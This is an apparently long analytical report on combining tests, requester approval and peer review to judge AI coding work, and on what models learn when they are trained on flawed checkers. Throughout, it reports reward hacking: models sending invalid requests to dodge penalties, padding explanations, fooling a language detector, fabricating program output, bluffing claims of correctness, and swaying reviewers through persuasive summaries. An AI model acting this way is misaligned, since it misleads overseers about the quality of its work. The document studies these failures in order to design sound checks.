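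0.60 × 0.76 / (0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.12) = 0.456 / 0.504 ≈ 0.90

| Rule | Passing work that is sound | Sound work that fails | Jobs in which the requester is decisive | Faulty jobs in which the requester is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 83% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tests and requester must both approve | 90% | 24% | 69% | 30% |
| Either tests or requester is enough | 72% | 1% | 31% | 70% |
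| Any two of tests, requester and peers | 86% | 4% | 27% | 40% |

Requiring both approvals makes a pass more trustworthy, but it also fails almost a quarter of sound work.

### Whom the adviser would try to sway

If work must both pass the tests and get the requester's approval, the requester's verdict decides the outcome whenever the tests pass, which happens in 69% of jobs. If either is enough, the requester's verdict decides the outcome only when the tests fail. Under the two-of-three rule, it decides the outcome when the tests and the peers give different results.

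The share of all jobs in which the requester's verdict is decisive can mislead a designer who is worried about persuasion. When either signal is enough to pass the work, that share is 31%, but it consists mostly of faulty jobs, where an adviser gains most from a favorable verdict. If an adviser can raise the requester's chance of accepting faulty work from 40% to 100%, the work's chance of passing rises by 0.6 times the chance that the requester is decisive on faulty work. The increase is 18 percentage points when both signals must approve, 24 when two of three must approve, and 42 when either is enough.

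If every adviser could persuade the requester in this way, the share of passing work that is sound would fall to 83% when both must approve, the same as with tests alone, and to 76% under the two-of-three rule. When either is enough, all the work would pass, and 60% of it would be sound.

When a pass from either the tests or the requester is enough, an adviser needs to influence only the signal that is easiest to influence. When two of three signals must be passes, it needs to influence the two easiest. When the tests and the requester must both pass the work, the adviser has to get past both. But requiring both also gives the most power to a requester who wants to avoid paying, because the requester can fail any work by refusing it. Under the two-of-three rule, a refusal changes the label for only 18.5% of sound jobs.

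### Vetoes, weights and fallbacks

Requiring both approvals gives each signal a veto. A designer can limit the damage from a bad veto by requiring evidence for it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to supply such evidence in competitive programming, where contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated problems. ARBITER reads the problem and a candidate program, runs its own experiments and gives a verdict. If it predicts that the program will run but fail, it also submits an input meant to trigger the failure.

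A separate checker confirms that an input is legal and compares the program's behaviour on it with that of a reference solution. A legal input that breaks the program proves it faulty, even if it passed the official tests. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove the program correct, so this evidence can only justify rejecting a program.

Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before users found inputs that broke them. ARBITER broke about 51% of these programs, while the same model broke 31% before training. If a similar check caught half of the faulty migrations that pass the tests, without rejecting any sound ones, about 90% of passing work would be sound (0.57 / (0.57 + 0.06)), the same as with the requester's veto. But only 5% of sound work would fail, compared with 24% under the veto.

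Most migrations have no reference solution or exact definition of a legal input, so proof this strong may be rare. An input that breaks the code also can't show that the code is hard to maintain. An adviser would try to persuade the reviewer to stop looking, while a rival who wanted to block sound work would have to find a fault that doesn't exist.

The reward also needs to encourage the reviewer to investigate. When Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once, because 85% of the training programs were faulty and it could guess that a program was faulty without checking. They then gave 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 for an input that made it fail. The Qwen team's trace monitor also bases its veto on evidence, withdrawing credit for a pass when it finds a known shortcut.

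A weighted average can give one signal a veto, even though it looks more flexible, because each signal's power depends on the passing threshold as well as the weights. Suppose the tests have a weight of 0.45, the requester 0.30 and the peers 0.25, and work passes if the approving signals total at least 0.5. Any two signals reach that total, so this is the two-of-three rule, and the peers' vote counts as much as the tests'. If the requester raises the threshold to 0.6, the requester and the peers can no longer pass work together, so the tests gain a veto. This makes the tests decisive in 80% of jobs instead of 35%.

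If the requester pays in proportion to the average and sets no threshold, every signal affects the payment on every job. Persuading the requester to accept faulty work raises the expected payment by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 of the full amount. The adviser would work on whichever signal offers the largest gain for the least effort. It could also make up for failure on one signal with strength on another, such as offsetting a missing rollback with a polished presentation.

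A fallback rule uses a second signal when the first produces no answer. Suppose the tests decide the label if they finish running, and the requester decides it if they crash. The tests pass 95% of sound work and 30% of faulty work, while the requester accepts 80% of sound work and 40% of faulty work. Only advisers with faulty work therefore benefit from crashing the tests.

If all of them did so, 78% of passing work would be sound. If they could also persuade the requester every time, the figure would be 59%, slightly below the share of sound work among all submissions. Cursor's Composer learned to exploit a similar loophole by sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The requester can close the loophole by rerunning crashed tests and counting a second crash as a fail, or by relying instead on a signal that is stricter with faulty work, such as an audit.

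Allowing appeals to the requester when work fails the tests is equivalent to accepting work that either the tests or the requester approves. Random audits also replace one signal with another, but chance determines when this happens, at a rate the adviser can't change.

### Information gained and leakage added

An extra signal strengthens the incentive for honesty only if it adds information the existing label lacks. Della Penna measures this with the logarithmic score, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to the verdict that occurred.

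Suppose the adviser knows whether its migration is sound. If it reports this honestly, the forecast of a test pass is 0.95 for sound work and 0.30 for faulty work. If it keeps the knowledge to itself, its best forecast is always 0.69, the overall pass rate. Honesty raises its expected score by 0.256. This difference is the mutual information between the test verdict and what the adviser knows, written I(tests; *s*), where *s* is the adviser's private knowledge. When the requester's verdict is added and the adviser must forecast both, the chain rule gives

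I(tests, requester; *s*) = I(tests; *s*) + I(requester; *s* | tests)

The last term, the information the requester's verdict adds once the test result is known, is 0.045, which brings the total to 0.301. The verdict alone would provide 0.084, so nearly half of its information repeats the test result. The peers add 0.104 to the tests, more than twice as much as the requester.

The chain rule applies when the adviser's forecast covers each verdict separately. Merging the verdicts into a single pass or fail discards some information.

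| What the adviser must forecast | Expected gain from honesty |
|---|---|
| Test verdict | 0.256 |
| Test and requester verdicts, recorded separately | 0.301 |
| All three verdicts, recorded separately | 0.393 |
| One label that requires both tests and requester | 0.216 |
| One label that requires either tests or requester | 0.156 |
| One label that requires any two of three | 0.309 |

Requiring both approvals makes a pass more trustworthy but gives a weaker incentive than using the tests alone, because a fail becomes much less informative. Of the work that fails, 29% is sound, compared with 10% under the tests alone. A requester can still require both approvals before using the work, but score the adviser on each verdict separately.

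The cost of an extra signal is the leakage it brings. With the tests alone, an adviser that reports sound work earns between ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00 and ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05. Adding the requester widens this to between ln 0.01 ≈ −4.61 and ln 0.76 ≈ −0.27, a payment range of about 4.33. If the tests leak nothing and the requester's verdict has leakage ε, the change in the honest report's guaranteed average lead over silence is

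0.045 − 2 × 4.33 × ε

which is negative once ε exceeds about 0.005. In the worst case, then, a requester whose chance of accepting shifts by one percentage point after reading a confident summary weakens the guarantee more than its verdict strengthens it. Peers who inspect the migration without seeing the adviser's claims would probably be a better addition. Della Penna proposes testing this trade-off by adding tests, audits, peer judgments and later outcomes one at a time, and measuring the information and the leakage that each brings.

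### When leakages add up, and when they don't

Della Penna proves that when several signals can leak, the combined label leaks at most the sum of their separate leakages, whatever the combination rule. The proof requires the signals to be independent once the reports and the decision are fixed, both in the working system and in the announced procedure. A designer can then replace the working signals with their reference versions one at a time, and each replacement changes the label's probabilities by no more than that signal's leakage.

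For example, suppose an adviser can raise its faulty work's chance of passing the tests by 0.02, of being accepted by 0.10 and of winning peer approval by 0.03. The chance of a favorable combined label can then rise by at most 0.15, the sum of these increases. Under the two-of-three rule it rises by less, from 0.235 to 0.300, because each signal is decisive in fewer than half of the faulty jobs.

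Signals that are not independent can leak information together even when each looks clean on its own. Della Penna's counterexample uses two random bits, which could stand for two reviewers' verdicts on a borderline migration. Under the announced procedure, each reviewer passes the migration half the time, independently of the other. In the working system, the first reviewer still passes it half the time, but the second gives the same verdict if the adviser reported honestly and the opposite verdict if it did not.

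The second reviewer therefore also passes the migration half the time, whatever the adviser does. Anyone who checks the reviewers separately will measure zero leakage for both. But comparing the two verdicts shows whether the adviser's report was honest, because they match after an honest report and differ after a dishonest one.

| Rule | Chance of a pass under the announced procedure | After an honest report | After a dishonest report |
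|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if the reviewers disagree | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Pass if at least one approves | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Pass only if both approve | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Della Penna uses the rule in the top row, which has a leakage of 0.5. Few requesters would adopt that rule, but the ordinary rule in the second row also rewards the dishonest adviser with a guaranteed pass. When both must approve, the same dependence penalizes dishonesty, so the danger depends on the rule as well as the reviewers.

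A designer can prevent this problem by giving the reviewers separate sources of randomness, different underlying models and no shared inputs. Otherwise, the designer has to test the verdicts jointly or use privacy-based limits on leakage, which don't require independence.

A more familiar kind of dependence arises when the requester accepts the work because the tests passed. If the requester always follows the test result, requiring both approvals is the same as using the tests alone, and 83% of passing work is sound rather than 90%. When two of three approvals are enough, the tests and the requester always agree, so the peers' vote never changes the result. An adviser that finds a loophole in the tests then gets both of the approvals it needs.

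Counting this evidence twice also makes the requester overconfident. Someone who treated the two approvals as independent would conclude that the work had a 94% chance of being sound. If only half of requesters follow the tests and the rest judge for themselves, work that receives both approvals has an 86% chance of being sound. The requester can avoid this dependence by recording its verdict before it sees the test result, but it then has to review some work that the tests would have screened out.

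### Experiments with coding agents

Researchers have tested combined signals mostly as a way to choose among several attempts at the same problem. A verifier is a program or model that scores an attempt. An execution-based verifier runs tests on the patch, while an execution-free verifier reads the patch, and sometimes the agent's trace, without running anything.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used two verifiers to choose among 26 attempts by a coding agent at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The execution-based verifier used tests written by another agent and the project's existing regression tests, which check that old features still work. The execution-free verifier was a model that read the whole trace of an attempt and estimated the probability that the attempt was correct. The combined verifier kept only the attempts that this model ranked highest, chose among them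 by test results, and used the model's score to break ties.

| Method of choosing an attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No choice, single attempt | 34.4% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reading model alone | 42.8% |
| Combined, with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Combined, without the initial filter | 49.8% |
| Combined, full method | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

Combining the two verifiers gained 16.6 points over a single attempt, almost the sum of their separate gains of 9.3 and 8.4. This suggests that they mostly helped on different problems. Jain and colleagues found that on most problems, fewer than 20% of the written tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones, so the tests often produced ties. A few tests even passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The initial filter probably helped by removing bad patches before those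 tests could score them above correct ones.

The filter also lets the reading model veto an attempt, and the agent's own words can influence that model. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the final patch, the result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Part of the difference may come from useful evidence in the trace, such as command output. But on one incorrect attempt, the model's attention was concentrated on passages where the agent said its fix worked. Attention is weak evidence of what caused a verdict, but this pattern fits the experiments in which rewritten reasoning changed judges' decisions.

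In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) kept traces away from their verifiers partly for this reason. One agent explored the code and wrote a weighted checklist, and a separate model used it to score each patch. Using the checklists alone to choose among 16 attempts solved 40.6% of problems with one coding model and 54.2% with another. Using tests written by an agent solved 33.6% and 49.0%. Tests are therefore not always the stronger signal, at least when an agent has to write them from scratch.

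*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used a combined signal as a training reward. Its verifier scores an attempt from 0 to 1 without running the code. An attempt that passes the tests receives 1 plus this score, one that finishes but fails receives just the score, and an unfinished one receives the score minus 0.5. A passing attempt therefore never receives less than a failing one, and the verifier's score mainly separates attempts with the same test result.

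The model trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained on tests alone. The table gives the results on four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tests alone | Execution-free alone | Combined | Poorly calibrated execution-free alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 21.0% |
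| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

The combined reward did best on every benchmark, but by small margins. The 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of its 500 problems. The last column is for a verifier that was about as good at picking the best attempt, but whose scores did not match how often attempts succeeded. Shum and colleagues did not combine that verifier with tests, but its results show that a signal can be good at picking the best attempt and still be unsafe to add to a training reward.

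The gains from reading an attempt may also shrink with stronger coding models. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested both kinds of verifier on eight attempts per problem by two newer models. The verifier from *SWE-RM* beat a random choice by about 3 points with each model. The checklists beat it by 4.2 points with the first model and 1.1 with the second. Several attempts often tied for the highest checklist score (on 89% of problems with the second model), so an execution-free signal does not always break ties.

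Yao and colleagues also trained a model on checklist scores for unfinished attempts and found that these scores ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the tests only 60% to 65% of the time. They suggest combining the two signals. The low agreement could mean that the checklist scores add information the tests don't provide, but it could also come from noise in the checklist scores.

All of these coding-agent experiments use hidden tests to decide what counts as solved, so a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a faulty patch that passes them. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored poorly on the checklists. GPT-5, given the human fix and tests as a guide, judged 54% of the failed checklist items useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken.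 If these judgments are right, the checklists find faults that the tests miss, but rejecting a patch for any failed item would also reject a good deal of sound work.

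## What do models learn when they are trained on imperfect labels?

The guarantee *m* > D + 2Lε assumes an adviser that works out which report brings the highest reward, but a model in training need not calculate or intend anything. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models on code and mathematics, the model makes several attempts at a task and an automatic checker scores each one. The training algorithm then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Cursor's Composer learned to send invalid requests this way because those requests escaped a penalty.

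Most of the experiments described here use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If three of eight attempts pass, those three score 0.625 above the average and become more likely, while the other five score 0.375 below it and become less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that group.

### Errors that average out

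Suppose the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an attempt is correct. As before, let e₀ be the share of faulty work that passes and e₁ the share of sound work that fails. If an attempt has a chance *c* of being correct, its expected reward is

*c* × (1 − e₁) + (1 − *c*) × e₀ = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × *c*

With the earlier error rates of 0.30 and 0.05, the average reward is 0.30 + 0.65 × *c*, where *c* is the share of correct work. A model that goes from 20% to 60% correct raises its average reward from 0.43 to 0.69, so better work still earns more. Comparing each reward with the group average cancels the constant 0.30, and the errors only shrink the signal to 65% of its full strength. If the two error rates add up to 1, the signal disappears. If they add up to more than 1, faulty work earns more than correct work on average.

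*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors, several of which found that models can still learn when the checker makes many errors. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training the model Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

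In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied the two error rates separately when training models on code. The table gives each run's highest average score on the unit tests.

| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

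The score changes little until both rates are high. But most of these figures come from a single run, and they show each run's best score, which leaves out any later decline. The formula also predicts no learning when both rates are 50%, so the 0.781 in that cell may largely reflect what the model could do before training. If so, training added only about 0.11 in the cleanest cell, and the losses in the other cells are larger than they look.

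Other results show limits to this tolerance. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In El Mansouri's experiments, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, though Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this to the training settings.

A model's score can also rise when its training labels are bad. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B completely random rewards, and its score on the same mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data already included benchmark problems, since the model could complete more than half of them from their opening words. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but improvement on an old benchmark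 is weak evidence that the labels were good.

### When the same fault always passes

The formula treats e₀, the false-positive rate, as fixed. Suppose that 20% of a model's migrations are sound, 5% lack only a rollback, which the tests miss, and 75% have faults that the tests catch. The tests then pass 5 of every 80 faulty migrations, or about 6%, so the formula predicts that training will work almost as well as it would with a perfect checker. But a migration that lacks only a rollback always gets the same reward as a sound one and is easier to produce. If training makes such migrations more common, the false-positive rate rises, and it reaches 100% once the model produces nothing else.

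In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding them to a perfect checker for long decimal sums. Their models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with the perfect checker. Moderate random error delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other learned to fool the language detector, and both could then learn arithmetic. But if the checker rejects all work on some kind of task, the model gets no signal there and can't get around the errors. This may partly explain why the Qwen team saw gains from filtering out poor tasks.

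Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was accepting almost everything by step 50, and accuracy stalled because good and bad attempts received the same reward. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi give a final accuracy of 85.6% for the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language. The model put the polite word in front of correct working, whereas the programming language's name led it to write code that it could not run and then make up the output.

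Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended largely on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value let through fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse training, probably because it steadily pushed the model towards over- or underestimates.

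Models also exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model judge provided the reward and tended to approve stock introductory phrases. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of one such phrase.

### A test suite with natural gaps

Weak tests also make systematic errors, since they pass the same faulty program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether training on such tests does harm, and fixed the main predictions and analysis before collecting the data. The tasks were 250 short Python problems from the public MBPP collection. One group of runs used the original tests for reward, about three per problem, and the other used a separate suite of about 105 per problem. Before training, about 15% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the larger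 suite.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps, five times with each kind of test suite, and scored all the resulting models on 292 other problems using the larger kind. The models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower than those trained on the larger suites. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance for calling the effect small. But the models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, so their training scores overstated their ability.

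Training did reward faulty code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger suite or disagreements about conventions. In 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded attempt, every rewarded attempt failed the larger suite, so the rewards in these groups did not favor better code.

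Even so, the share of rewarded false positives did not grow. Zhang repeated the design with two models from other developers, then ran new 800-step training with both. The share did not grow there either, although the test could have missed a moderate rise in one of the models. The untrained models were already producing the same wrong outputs. On the problem that produced the most false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

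This last detail suggests why the gaps did so little damage. A keyword that always passes rewards the same behaviour on every task, whereas a gap in one problem's tests rewards a mistake that is useless on the next. The models were also very small and gained less than three points on the held-out MBPP problems from either suite, so even a loss of 0.75 points would have been a sizeable share of the benefit.

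When trained on the original tests, the first model improved 1.6 points less on held-out problems whose own tests were weak, which hints at harm. The second model showed the reverse, and Zhang treats the finding as exploratory.

### Exact scores for flawed checkers

In Zhang's study, the larger suite was itself faulty, so a slow manual audit was necessary. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with an exact answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model reads a decision and explains which features caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. It scores each explanation for including those features and leaving out the rest.

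The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each of several flawed checkers. The exact program also scored every output, but its scores did not affect training. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where two figures appear together, they are from two runs.

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
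| Language model judge | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only the final decision | 0.714 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores needless ones | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the features given are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

The checker that tested only whether the listed features were sufficient could not detect padding, because a list of every feature is always sufficient. The model learned to list seven or eight features instead of five or six. In the first run, the checker's average score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

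Checking only the final decision failed for a different reason. The model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so every attempt in a group passed, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The checker with a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features did about as much damage as the one that rewarded padding. At that rate it misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations, which may be why it did so much damage despite the evidence that models tolerate noise. Its scores were low, 0.515 and 0.346 in the two runs, so a developer would have known that something was wrong. The checker that rewarded padding gave near-perfect scores.

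The missing rule and the language model judge did no measurable harm. With either one, explanations got the wrong scores but mostly stayed in the right order, and GRPO learns from the differences in score within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues tested only one judge in one run, so this result is weak evidence about judges in general.

They then repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software, including runs on a second model. The flawed checker lowered the true score every time, and by more than two standard errors in seven of the ten. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

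### What the training record leaves out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how reward can rise while correctness falls, assuming that the checker never rejects correct work. If the checker accepts 50% of attempts and 30% of those are faulty, 35% of all attempts are correct. If acceptance then rises to 70% and the faulty share of accepted work rises to 55%, the share of all attempts that are correct falls to 31.5%.

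In the analysis, two effects explain a growing share of faulty work. First, accepted errors influence each update in proportion to how common they are, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, the adjustment that makes correct attempts more likely may also make accepted errors more likely, though it can instead suppress them.

Whether a given checker does harm can depend on how the model behaves before training. In a simple simulation, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result by Khalifa and colleagues, who first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

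Moya and colleagues also prove that errors the tests accept can't be detected from the training record alone. Suppose one requester needs migrations to have a working rollback and another doesn't, and both use the same tests to train the same model. Both runs produce the same kinds of attempts, verdicts and internal adjustments, because the tests are the only source of reward. Yet some of the migrations that pass are faulty for the first requester, while all of them are correct for the second. A monitor that has only the record can't distinguish the two cases, even with more detailed logs from the same checker, so it can't detect the first requester's errors without raising just as many false alarms for the second.

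The proof does not rule out monitors that have other information about what the task requires. A reviewer who reads the attempts and knows that rollback matters adds information missing from the record. The Qwen team's list of forbidden shortcuts gave its trace monitor such information.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those digits right and the others wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this failure easy by including copied hints in 30% of the examples they first used to train the model.

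Audits reversed the result. The researchers added a correction that makes errors found in audits less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of accepted answers.

Egashira and colleagues had less success with a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps rescued the runs that had stalled. Preventing collapse required using it every other step, and even then the model usually kept the habit the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

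### Rewards for claiming that work is correct

When an adviser vouches for its own migration, tests can refute the claim but never confirm it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards such claims. In its coding task, a model reviews a program and either says it is correct or says it has a bug and gives an input meant to trigger it. The model receives a reward of *b* for every claim of correctness and *r* for an input that triggers a bug.

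On a faulty program, a claim of correctness is a bluff that always earns *b*. Looking for the bug succeeds with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. Within a group that contains both answers, training favours honesty only if

*pr* / *b* > 1

With *p* = 0.7, *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, the ratio is 0.875, so training favours the bluff. This can happen even if the model is quite good at finding bugs.

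Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on logic puzzles, on code with two models, and on school mathematics problems that a model could decline to answer. They define collapse as honest verdicts on at most 20% of faulty programs, or of the corresponding cases in the other tasks. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The threshold is least certain for code, where the only run at 0.95 collapsed and the only run at 2 was reliably honest.

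Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. A reward that checks each piece of evidence encourages better evidence, which raises *p*. The researchers compared this with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same initial average. At a ratio of 0.95 on the logic puzzles, all four models trained with the checker recovered from an early fall and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed.

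The early fall occurred because rewarding the model for calling sound programs "correct" also makes it more likely to say the same of faulty ones. On code, honest verdicts fell almost to zero at a ratio of 1.25 and were still recovering when training ended.

Rewarding bug reports too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, both ended close to where they had started.

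The models that collapsed on the easier logic puzzles could still distinguish conclusions that followed from those that didn't. Before training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. In all ten collapsed models, this classifier still scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones in 92% to 99% of pairs. So a requester can't assume that an adviser's false assurance reflects its best assessment of the work.

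Rewarding only claims with valid evidence kept the logic models at least 90% honest throughout. This works because a puzzle's answer can be proved or disproved. Nobody can prove that a migration has no faults, but a requester can reward specific evidence, such as the output of a rollback test, rather than a general assurance.

### From small models to working advisers

The error rate alone doesn't separate the harmful cases from the others.

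| Error in the label | How common it was at first | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals in mathematics, reported by Gupta and Joshi | 40% of questions | 4 points lost by one model; another collapsed at 30% |
| Scattered gaps in tests, studied by Zhang | 15% of passing programs | No loss larger than 0.75 points |
| Blindness to padding, studied by Arunkumar and colleagues | Worse explanation preferred 21% of the time | Lower true score in every run, by varying amounts |
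| Partial check of an answer, studied by Moya and colleagues | 30% of the initial training examples | 2.2% of answers correct |
| Payment for unchecked claims, studied by Bottman and Oblomkov | Every such claim | Mostly bluffing well below the threshold |

In the last three rows, the models could already produce one simple behaviour that earned the reward across tasks. The gaps in Zhang's tests did not allow for such a behaviour.

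The effect of imperfect labels is harder to predict for the systems that people now use as advisers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. The review found no training studies of checkers for agents on long tasks.

Null results from small models are probably the least likely to hold for more capable models, because a model can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the rewarded behaviour. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the flawed checker did Phi-3.5-mini no clear harm at first. When they gave the model more preliminary training and changed nothing else, it learned to pad its explanations and its true score fell. A more capable coding model might find a shortcut that works across many test suites, such as retrieving the original fix, as the Qwen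 team's coding agent sometimes did.

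## How can a designer measure a label's errors and the influence over it?

Error rates from a benchmark may not hold for a particular requester's tests and advisers, so designers have to measure their own label. They can inspect finished work to find out how often the label is wrong, but they need a controlled comparison to find out whether the adviser's account of the work changed the label.

### Correcting a pass rate

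Suppose an adviser has delivered 1,200 migrations, and the hidden tests have run on all of them. The requester draws 200 at random, including some that failed, and pays experts to inspect them carefully. The experts find 120 sound migrations, of which 114 had passed the tests, and 80 faulty ones, of which 24 had passed. The tests therefore pass 95% of sound work and 30% of faulty work, as in the earlier examples.

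Of the other 1,000 migrations, 69% passed. If a share *x* of them is sound, then 0.69 = 0.95 × *x* + 0.30 × (1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.60

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. It corrects the average but can't show which passing migrations are faulty.

The corrected figure is less certain than the pass rate because the requester has only estimated the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula with one term for each estimated rate. In this example, the variance is

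(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,000 + 0.40² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 80 + 0.60² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 120) / 0.65² ≈ 0.0018

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 52% to 68%. An interval computed from the pass rate alone would be narrower, from 66% to 72%, but would exclude the true value.

The correction is a poor use of 200 inspections. The inspections alone give an estimate that 60% of the work is sound, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.4 for the corrected figure. Even unlimited test results would only reduce the corrected figure's margin to 7.2 points. Lee and colleagues found the same with seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the judges was accurate enough there for the correction to beat human labels alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

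Prediction-powered inference uses the same inspections more efficiently. It treats the test results as predictions of the experts' verdicts and measures the average gap between them. In the inspected sample, 138 migrations passed and 120 were sound, so the pass rate was 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from the 69% pass rate of the other migrations gives an estimate that 60% are sound. The method needs no separate error rates and also works for numerical labels, such as how many weeks late a project finished.

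A tuned version gives the tests less weight when they are unreliable. It starts with the share of inspected work that is sound and adds λ times the difference in pass rates (uninspected minus inspected jobs). If λ is 0, the tests have no effect, and if λ is 1, this is the ordinary method. The best value here is about 0.61. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each version, and the last two rows of the table follow from those variances.

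| Method | Estimated share of sound work | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without correction | 69% | ±2.9 points |
| Correction, if the error rates were known exactly | 60% | ±4.4 points |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 60% | ±8.4 points |
| 200 inspections alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 60% | ±5.3 points |

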